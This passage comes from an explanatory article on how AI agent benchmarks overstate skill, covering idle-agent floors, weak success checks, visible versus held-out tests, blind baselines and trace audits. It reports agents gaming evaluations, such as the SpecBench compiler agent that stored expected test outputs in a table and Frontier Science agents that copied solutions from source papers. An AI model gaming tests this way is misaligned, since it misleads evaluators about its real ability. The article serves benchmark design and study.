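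Variation also means that evaluators need more attempts to compare agents. If two agents would succeed in 50% and 55% of attempts over the long run, an evaluator needs nearly 1,600 attempts by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Freezing the site doesn't entirely remove the need for repeated attempts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

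Designers can use both versions, as Machado and colleagues did when they scored the same algorithms in fixed and sticky games. The pairs of scores were more informative than either score alone. On Space Invaders, the Brute outscored DQN by 1,432 points to 673 in the fixed version, but the Brute scored only 148 in the sticky one. An evaluator could likewise run a web agent on both the frozen site and the changing one. The frozen score would remain comparable from year to year, and the drop on the changing site would show how much of the frozen score depended on the site staying the same.

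## Success checks and instructions that let the hard part be skipped

A task can let agents pass without the advertised skill even if it has an unpredictable world, a fair time limit and a sensible stopping rule. The correct end state may be the same as the starting state, the success check may inspect only part of the result, or the instructions may include decisions that the agent was supposed to make.

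### When the right result is no change

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench gives an agent company rules, a database and a simulated customer with a request. In some of its 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, applies the fare rules and refuses. The success check compares the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, searches the agent's messages for required text. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, so if the task has no required text, an agent that never replies gets the same result as one that refuses for the right reason.

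An agent that does nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks when Zhu and colleagues tested it. o3-mini-high and an agent based on GPT-4o each passed 35% of the airline tasks, according to slides by Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The idle agent looks even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of *k* attempts. A language model's score falls as *k* grows because it sometimes fails tasks it has passed before, while the idle agent's score stays at 38%.

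Any other airline score has to be read against this floor. The idle agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks, so an agent's overall score is

$$s = 0.38\,a + 0.62\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of those 19 tasks that it passes and $b$ is its share of the other 31, which require some action. Princeton's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists o4-mini High first with 56%, or 28 tasks. If it passed all 19 of the idle agent's tasks, it passed only 9 of the other 31, or 29%. At the opposite extreme, it passed 28 of the 31, or 90%, and none of the 19. The overall score doesn't show where between 29% and 90% the model's success rate on the harder group lies. For a score of 35%, the range is 0 to 56%.

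Reporting $a$ and $b$ separately avoids a problem with rescaling the scores so that the floor counts as zero. The rescaling formula, $(s - 0.38)/0.62$, turns 56% into 29% and 35% into −5%, but it assumes that every agent passes all 19 tasks. A real agent can fail them by giving in to the customer, which an idle agent never does. An agent that scores below the floor may have made many correct bookings and also granted several forbidden refunds.

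Refusal tasks are still worth including, since an agent that grants forbidden refunds costs its employer money. A better check might require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it is refusing. Designers could also pair each refusal task with a nearly identical one in which the ticket is refundable, and give credit only for getting both right. An agent that does nothing or refunds everything would then fail every pair.

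It is unclear whether an idle agent can still score points on later versions of the benchmark. *τ²-Bench* (2025) divides its checks into categories, including what the agent told the customer and which actions it took. These checks can catch an idle agent, but only in tasks that use them.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, describes many fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in its announcement of the next version, *𝜏³-Bench*. Outside audits prompted many of them. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. The fixes correct wrong expected actions and tighten the criteria for success, but the announcement doesn't include a score for an agent that does nothing. The new version also adds banking tasks, which should be less vulnerable because success depends on the agent making the right updates to a database, such as freezing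 a card or opening a dispute.

### Checks that inspect part of the result

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones, slightly more than the idle agent, because any text the check required appeared somewhere in the reply. The check didn't test whether the agent had picked out the right answer.

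Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in WebArena, where agents answer questions and carry out tasks on copies of websites. The language model that judges some of the answers accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A", and it missed some plain errors. One question asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct. They estimate that such faults inflate WebArena scores by 1.4–5.2%.

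The error was much larger in KernelBench, where agents write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The check runs each kernel and a trusted reference on the same random inputs and compares the results. The inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one layout can pass.

Random values can also fail to expose an error. Zhu and colleagues mention the function relu(x − 2), which equals x − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every random x lies between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 passes. Larger inputs would expose it. In another of their examples, mean(softmax(x)), the problem is the task itself. Softmax turns *n* numbers into *n* fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that returns 1/*n* without doing the calculation is correct,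 so the designer would have to change the task to make it harder.

To estimate the overall error, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to reveal them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a large collection of kernels from an earlier project. The original check had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. Since all the kernels came from one project, the error could be larger or smaller for other systems.

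The tests in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, also accept some wrong answers. One task is to fix seaborn, a charting library that could not fit a curve when some data were missing. One agent's repair removes missing values from the x and y columns separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. It passes because the test deletes x and y values from the same rows. A user with a single missing x would get an error. If x were missing from row 3 and y from row 7, the columns would have equal lengths, and the repair would fit a curve to values from mismatched rows without warning.

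Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks with incorrect repairs. Average scores were only about 2% too high, but small errors can change a ranking when the leading scores are close, and adding better tests changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

A check can also rely on a sign of success that can appear even when the attempt has failed. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, whether or not the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5%. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers achieved perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

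### Visible tests and held-out tests

An agent that can run the tests while it works can keep changing its program until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the resulting scores overstate the program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

For each task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The researchers then score the finished program on held-out tests that combine those features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select, join and group records, and a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets, so the held-out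 tests add no new requirements. The gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had created. Each feature worked alone, but a user who combined them would soon hit failures.

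Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, so those tests hardly distinguished the agents. Held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

Larger programs had more severe failures. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so program length is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for individual features.

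They call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but the name covers two different kinds of failure. In the most extreme example, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs like the database, whose parts worked separately but not together.

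An honest agent that isn't skilled enough to combine the features would also produce a gap. The gap therefore measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to game them. Zhao and colleagues found support for this reading when they added tests of combined features to the visible set. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work once it had a reason to. The compiler gap grew by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed, probably because combining the features was too hard for the agents.

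Hidden tests are useful whichever explanation is right, since the visible score was misleading in both cases. But they are also limited in number, so a program that scores as well on them as on the visible tests may still fail on a combination that nobody tested.

### Instructions that make the agent's decisions

Hidden tests raise the question of what a designer may fairly test without mentioning it. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, Gabor (2026) faced this question after asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, a program that tracks changes to files. The result passed a simple set of hidden tests, but closer inspection revealed four issues. Two violated the instructions, so Gabor could add tests for them. One was a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program could record and modify files outside the project folder it was supposed to manage.

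This is a serious fault, but the instructions had not mentioned it. Gabor writes that if he were auditing the task, he would reject a test for it as too strict, because it would penalise the agent for breaking an unstated rule. The rule could be added to the instructions, but doing this for every constraint and unusual case would reduce the task to following a detailed list, while a professional developer has to think of many of those cases without help.

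The fairness argument is strong. A failure should be evidence that the agent lacks the skill, but an agent that had no way to know about a requirement may fail for another reason. Benchmark designers also have to defend their tests to people whose systems failed them, which is easiest when the instructions stated the requirement. But a pass then no longer shows whether the agent would have noticed the danger without being told. Gabor later ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, on the task. It did better on average but still allowed access outside the folder in 75% of a small number of runs.

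He recommends leaving out some requirements, especially ones that would be obvious to a human developer. But what counts as obvious is debatable. A reader of Gabor's post replied that a reasonable developer might postpone this protection in a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader guessed that agents would do better if told the code was for a valuable commercial product.

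As a compromise, the instructions could state the program's purpose without listing the protections it needs, as long as a competent developer would infer that it needs them. To check that the inference is fair, the designer could give the same instructions to several experienced developers and keep the hidden test only if nearly all of them passed it without being told about the protections. Running the task with and without the explicit rule would also distinguish agents that can't write the protection from those that don't think of it.

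Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, takes a stricter view of what the instructions must contain. He reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench and thinks many task writers write instructions as though they were trying to help the agent succeed, explaining which steps to take and what might go wrong. He would cut this advice and describe only the desired end state, in words that an experienced engineer would understand. But he also wants the description to be complete enough that any agent that satisfies it passes the tests. Gabor's hidden rule would break this requirement unless an experienced engineer would understand from the description that the program must stay inside its folder.

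Both of them would probably agree that an instruction should be removed if it tells the agent how to diagnose a fault it was supposed to find. Removing it makes the task harder without hiding anything the agent needs to know about the goal.

### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Bercovich argues that difficulty should be conceptual, meaning it comes from finding an approach, reasoning about the problem and working out why an attempt failed. Environmental difficulty comes from conditions around the problem, such as scarce memory or a slow build. He describes a related type as clerical, where an agent fails because, for example, it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number. A bigger task isn't conceptually harder if the agent only has to do more of the same.

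One of his own tasks shows that the line between conceptual and environmental difficulty isn't always clear. The agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer without anyone clicking through the installer. The conceptual difficulty was working out how to build an installation disc with every setup answer already filled in. The installation then took 30 to 60 minutes, and the agent had to keep checking whether it had finished. For most purposes this wait is environmental difficulty, but managing a slow installation is also part of a system administrator's job, so whether it belongs in the task depends on the skill the benchmark advertises.

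Some of the difficulty in a benchmark clearly doesn't measure any skill. In OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section had stopped working because the websites they relied on had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

τ-bench had this problem as well as its high floor. *SABER* (2025) found airline tasks with contradictory booking policies, and retail tasks in which a customer asked to pay with "the credit card" despite having several on file. Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* states that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or description. The remaining 26 form a cleaned version, described in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The listed reasons for exclusion include wrong answer keys and impossible dates,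 but not that an idle agent can pass, so the cleaned version may still have a floor of its own.

#### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Experts screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests before its release. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written success checks, reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. Their judgements led to the removal of 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in the Verified set came from the remainder.

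In 2026 OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after an internal audit that, as Buntz reports, found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve (27.6% of the set), not a random sample. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

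The 59.4% covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher than 16%, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in this way. It is probably still well below 59.4%, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, and tests that reject correct repairs are one cause of such failures.

Even 16% is enough to distort comparisons between strong agents. If two agents each solve about 80% of the problems, faulty tests may account for many of their failures. Further progress on those problems would also be hard to interpret, because a higher score might reflect better recall. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and a model that remembers the original repair could pass a test that rejects other correct repairs.

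#### Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent passes

Correcting a faulty task can show how much of its difficulty came from the fault. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks before and after the corrections in version 2.1. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on polyglot-c-py and from 5% to 69.2% on caffe-cifar-10, so most of the apparent difficulty of these tasks came from their faulty setup. Pass rates on many other corrected tasks changed by only a few percentage points. On overfull-hbox, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old check had accepted wrong outputs. A broken setup had left that check without a correct answer to compare against.

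Tasks that every agent fails are especially attractive to benchmark designers because they leave room for future models to improve. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the records behind a later version, Terminal-Bench 3, in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, covering 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. They found 125 tasks with no honest pass, meaning no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt.

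For each of these tasks, they looked at runs of the task author's own solution, runs that submitted nothing, and runs in which agents were told to pass by any means. They then applied a series of tests in a fixed order and put each task in the first category that fitted.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure failures account for at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
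| Agents can pass only by bypassing the check | 4 |
| The author's solution passes every recorded run, and none of the faults above applies | 78 |
| The records don't establish whether the task is solvable | 21 |

On a leaderboard, all 125 tasks would show 0%. For iron-codex, that score is some evidence that current agents can't do the task, because all 33 attempts failed, a typical failure used about 275,000 output tokens, and the author's solution worked. For pipeline-tied-weights, the score is no evidence about the agents, because all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

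The study's label for the group of 78, "certified-unsolved", is easy to read too much into. For 53 of those tasks, the records contain only one run of the author's solution, which is thin evidence that the task works reliably. A successful run of that solution also doesn't show that the check would accept a different correct one. Some of the 78 checks may reject good work, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified do.

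The categories also depend on judgement. An automated panel's decisions matched labels assigned by hand on 41 of 53 disputed attempts. Changing the threshold for infrastructure failures moved only one to three tasks, so the overall division doesn't depend much on that choice.

Low pass rates can also mislead reviewers before a task enters the benchmark. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues looked at 555 submissions that were closed without being accepted. The most common reason was that the task was too easy, but reviewers also rejected tasks that agents failed because of ambiguous instructions, a faulty check or results that varied from run to run.

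Agents can fail a sound task without ever reaching the problem its author had in mind, for example by using up their attempt installing software. The task would still count among the 78, because the author's solution passes and the agents do fail. The researchers had to read what the agents did to tell whether they failed at the advertised skill, and in some cases the records were too unclear to decide.

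## How to test whether a task requires the skill it names

The most direct way to test whether a task requires a skill is to give it to an agent that can't have the skill. If that agent passes, the task doesn't require it. The open-loop players in StarCraft and the idle agent on τ-bench were both restricted baselines, meaning agents that lack something the advertised skill needs. Designers can build such baselines before releasing a benchmark.

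### Building and comparing the baselines

The designer first names the skill precisely enough to tell which agents lack it. For example, "uses facts the customer gave earlier in the conversation" is specific enough because an agent that sees only the latest message can't do it, whereas "handles long conversations" is too vague. The designer then lists what an agent without the skill would lack, and removes only that from an otherwise capable agent.

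| Advertised skill | What to take away | Restricted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a request | All actions | An agent that does nothing |
| Choosing sensible actions | Any basis for the choice | Random actions |
| Reacting to events | Observations after the start | A fixed sequence of actions |
| Remembering | Everything before the current step | An agent that sees only the latest observation |
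| Understanding images | The image | An agent that sees only the text |

The restricted agent should be as strong as possible in every other way. If a blind agent has had no chance to prepare for working blind, it may fail only for that reason. The designer then runs the restricted and full agents on the same tasks, with the same harness, limits and success check. Using one model for both makes the comparison cleaner.

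Suppose a benchmark of 200 customer-service conversations is advertised as a test of memory. Early in each conversation, the customer mentions something that should matter later, such as a food allergy. Two agents use the same model, but the full agent sees the whole conversation and the restricted agent sees only the latest message.

| | Restricted agent passes | Restricted agent fails | Total |
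|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent passes | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Full agent fails | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The full agent scores 70% and the restricted one 48%, a difference of 22 percentage points. Because both attempted the same tasks, the standard error depends on the tasks where their results differ:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{50 + 6 - \frac{44^2}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

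Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $b$ is the number that only the full agent passes, and $c$ is the number that only the restricted agent passes. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 22 ± 6.7 points, or about 15 to 29, so seeing the earlier messages clearly helps this model.

The restricted agent scored 48%, with an interval of 41% to 55%, so it can pass about half the tasks without remembering anything. A designer who overlooked this might conclude that the benchmark works. The full agent passed 50 of the 104 tasks that the restricted agent failed, or 48%. That is a better guide to its memory than the 70% on the leaderboard, but it is still rough, because the restricted agent will have failed some easy tasks by chance. Running the restricted agent several times on each task would reduce this problem.

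A score of zero needs a confidence interval too. If a restricted agent passes none of 20 tasks, its true pass rate could still be as high as 14%. If it passes none of 200, the upper limit falls to about 1.5%.

The 96 passes don't show that the full agent has a poor memory, or that it ignored the earlier messages when it passed the same tasks. An agent may use a skill even when the task doesn't require it, as DQN did when it learned to react to the screen in Atari games that an agent could have won by replaying recorded moves.

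### Untrained networks on control tasks

Random play is usually a weak baseline, but an untrained neural network with random weights is a stronger one. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) ran small networks of this kind in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. Unlike an agent that picks random actions, such a network responds consistently to what it observes, so it can behave like a skilled controller by chance.

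One study tested 10,000 randomly guessed networks of each of three sizes on five standard control tasks, running each network for 20 episodes. On CartPole-v0, which has a 200-step limit, more than 3% of the simplest networks beat the 195-point threshold. At a 3% success rate, finding a solution would take about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

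Other tasks were harder. On Pendulum, the best network averaged −635 points, far below the −140 that Oller and colleagues counted as solved. On the continuous version of Mountain Car, one network scored 96, above the threshold of 90, but fewer than one in 1,000 networks of its size reached that threshold.

Oller and colleagues call CartPole trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms. Their result supports this, because an algorithm can solve the task with little more than lucky guesses at a network's weights. But a guessed network that keeps the pole up for 200 steps, or four seconds, does balance it for that long. The experiment therefore counts against CartPole-v0 as a test of learning, which was its main use, but not as a test of short-term balance.

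### Judging a sentence without its premise

Partial-input baselines have a longer history in language processing. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a large inference benchmark, it labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later benchmark, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

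The classifier was picking up the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For each premise, they had to write one true, one false and one undecided hypothesis. A quick way to write a false one is to add a negation, so words like "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. They often made true hypotheses by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The worked example in their instructions did the same, which probably encouraged the habit.

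Gururangan and colleagues then split the test examples into Easy ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and Hard ones, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, the best of three leading models they retrained, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. They conclude that such models relied heavily on the clues. The drop supports this, but 72.7% is still well above the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. On the Hard examples, DIIN must often have used either the premise or clues that the simple classifier had missed. The experiment doesn't show which, so it doesn't show how much inference DIIN could do.

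Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that an example is true or undecided. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on examples written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share some writing patterns.

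### Answering visual questions without the image

The same weakness is common in benchmarks that ask questions about images or video. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of such questions and measured 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. This ratio makes the benchmarks look somewhat worse than they are, because it doesn't allow for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that scores 50% with images would still score about 25%, half its original accuracy, by choosing at random. The chance rate should therefore appear beside any such ratio.

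Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that can't process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared and outscored human radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since radiologists can read X-rays, scoring below this model isn't evidence that they or the multimodal models lack that skill. But the result does mean that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't show that a model can read X-rays.

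The wording of the prompt affects a blind baseline. Models did better when they received the question as though an image were attached than when they were told the image was missing and asked to guess. In the first case, they often described an image that did not exist and reasoned from it. A designer who only asks models to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions the models can answer without the image.

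#### Training the blind agent

A blind agent may also do badly only because it hasn't learned the benchmark's patterns. To check for this, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide the test questions into five parts and train a text-only model on four of them, including the correct answers. They then score it on the fifth and repeat the process so that each part is held out of training once. The gain over the untrained model's score shows how much the model learned from patterns in the text.

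On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown on video, training raised the blind model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. More than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, the same procedure changed the score by less than one point, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the model already had. A designer can repair the counting questions by varying their answers, but questions that a model can answer from memory have to be rewritten or replaced.

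Testing an untrained model without visual input could have wrongly suggested that VSI-Bench requires vision. The model scored close to chance on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and MMStar (24.2), whose questions were selected because they need the image. After training, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. A near-chance score therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the tested model could have used.

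Models under evaluation may train on questions similar to the test's, though they don't normally train on its answers. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it. Patterns in the text could therefore account for most of the gain, though someone who saw only the first figure might credit all of it to better spatial reasoning.

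Brown and colleagues also released a version of VSI-Bench with 54% of the questions removed. On this version, the fine-tuned model's advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the advantage stayed at 12.4 on average, so the increase came from which questions they removed. But the deletions also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. They advise against treating the new version as a direct replacement.

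#### Removing each input in turn

Shortcuts can be in any part of the input. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks that test whether a model recognises when an image doesn't contain the answer. On one subset, a probe given only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing options or using standard wording. On another, a probe given only the image was also perfect, because it could detect where designers had masked part of the image. Neither probe did better than chance on the study's new benchmark.

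*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) runs each item in four ways: complete, without the image, without the question, and with only the answer options. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, includes runs without the image and runs without the question.

Some benchmarks do well on such tests. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six openly available models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without the image. This is good evidence that existing models can answer few of the questions that way, but a model trained on the benchmark's own patterns might do better, as happened on VSI-Bench.

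Multiple-choice options can also provide clues, since a wrong answer may look implausible even to someone who hasn't read the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models reasoning about complete questions often used some of the same strategies as when they saw only the options. One remedy is to withhold the options until the model has finished all its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models performed elsewhere if the options were withheld in this way.

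### Changing the task instead of the agent

Designers can also leave the agent alone and change the task so that the suspected shortcut no longer works. The change depends on which part of the task they suspect:

- A longer episode exposes slow failures, such as a cart that would drift off the track only after cart-pole's 500 steps.
- A stricter stopping rule can require the goal to hold for a second, or require the agent to declare that it has finished.
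- Disturbances such as sticky actions or random pushes make a recorded sequence unreliable.
- A varied start, with objects in new positions or different contents in the files, defeats an agent that has memorised one situation.

A test is easier to interpret if the designers make one change at a time and predict beforehand which agents will lose points. Even then, a lower score may mean only that the change made the task harder in some unrelated way. To check, the designers need an agent known to have the skill. Suppose a benchmark asks a robot arm to pick up a cup that always starts in the same place, and the designers want to know whether agents use the camera. They make two new versions. Version A moves the cup a few centimetres in each episode, and Version B moves it farther, sometimes to the edge of the arm's reach. The scores below are invented for illustration.

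| Agent | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of movements | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Agent under test | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| Expert controller that uses the camera | 95% | 94% | 45% |

In version A, the expert's score barely drops, so moving the cup has hardly made the task harder for an agent that can see and react. Most of the tested agent's 45-point drop therefore probably comes from losing a shortcut. In version B, the expert's score drops by 50 points, so the same 45-point drop doesn't show whether the tested agent relied on a shortcut.

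Another useful control is a harmless change, such as repainting the table, which would leave a recorded sequence working as well as before. If the tested agent's score fell after this change too, unfamiliar images might explain some of its loss in version A. Where no expert controller exists, people or a scripted solution can take its place. Song and colleagues used scripted demonstrations this way to confirm that their stricter checks could still be passed.

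These controls matter for *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a harder extension of τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the original benchmark's three domains and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the harder version. Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability.

However, the new tasks differ from the old ones in several ways at once. They require more varied combinations of tools, which could expose an agent that handles only familiar patterns. They also have vaguer, less cooperative customers and misleading database records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. A capable agent might lose points because of either of the last two changes, even if it never used a shortcut.

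Keren and colleagues checked that the tasks have solutions. They gave an agent the correct tool calls in shuffled order, with some details missing, and it had to reach the right result by talking to the simulated customer. The agent's success shows that a task is possible, but a skilled agent without hints might still do worse than on the old benchmark. Their method starts with a plain version of each task, with unambiguous instructions, and then makes it harder. Scores on the plain versions would help separate the effect of new tool combinations from that of difficult customers.

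### Auditing traces with HackDetect

Evaluators who can't rerun a benchmark may still have traces from earlier attempts. Shao and colleagues use these to test what they call *protocol validity*, the requirement that an agent needs the intended capability to earn its score under the whole evaluation procedure. Their method, HackDetect, has a language model look for evidence of three links in each trace:

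1. *Expose*: the evaluation made available information or control that could raise the score without the intended capability.
2. *Exploit*: the agent used it.
3. *Mislead*: the resulting score overstates the agent's capability.

If an agent opens a file containing the answers but nothing from the file affects its submission, HackDetect doesn't count the score as misleading. But a score can be misleading even when the agent exploits nothing. In one case, an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the required summary and still received full marks.

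Where a suitable comparison exists, the size of the error is

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ the score on the same task without it. One test task asked for a program that works out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A program that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without this advantage, so $G = 0.621$. Shuffling the variables closes the shortcut without making the real problem any harder, which makes this a well-controlled comparison.

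#### What the audit counted

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks and reported positive findings in 431 (18%). Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, account for 355 of the 431, with rates of 67.0% and 66.7%. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five had no positive findings.

The Frontier Science audit covered only the 494 attempts that passed, out of 960. The 67.0% is therefore the share of passes that depended on a shortcut, usually finding the source paper and copying its solution. It is the right figure for judging how far to trust a pass, but passes that depended on a shortcut make up about 34% of all attempts.

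AutoLab's 66.7% figure measures how many tasks need repair, not how often agents cheated. Its 24 positive cases are tasks in which a shortcut was available, and in several of them the agent wrote a genuine solution. In a sorting task, for example, the evaluation used the same data in all five timed trials, so a program could have saved its answer and reused it, but the agent wrote a real sorting program.

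For five other benchmarks, with 478 traces in total, Shao and colleagues audited only attempts that already looked suspicious. They note that the rates they found therefore don't generalise to each benchmark as a whole.

Only five cases had a comparison from which to calculate $G$, and the gaps ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. Two came from EdgeBench's developers, and one was the variable-order task, which Shao and colleagues built as a probe. The other two were the missing summary and a subset of Frontier Science traces. These five were chosen because a comparison was available, so they can't establish the typical error in the other positive findings.

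The Frontier Science gap is also less firmly established than the variable-order one. Its value, 0.447, equals the difference between the average for traces that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). If the estimate comes from that comparison, part of the gap may arise because problems whose papers are easy to find are also easier to solve. Rerunning the same problems with access to the papers blocked would give a cleaner estimate.

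#### How far to trust the judge

The judge's reliability is the other uncertainty. Its test used 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces, excluding three in which the model answered from memory without using tools. On the other 50, the judge flagged 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was therefore 0.94, and its recall, the share of copying that it found, was 0.76. With so few traces, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 61% to 87%.

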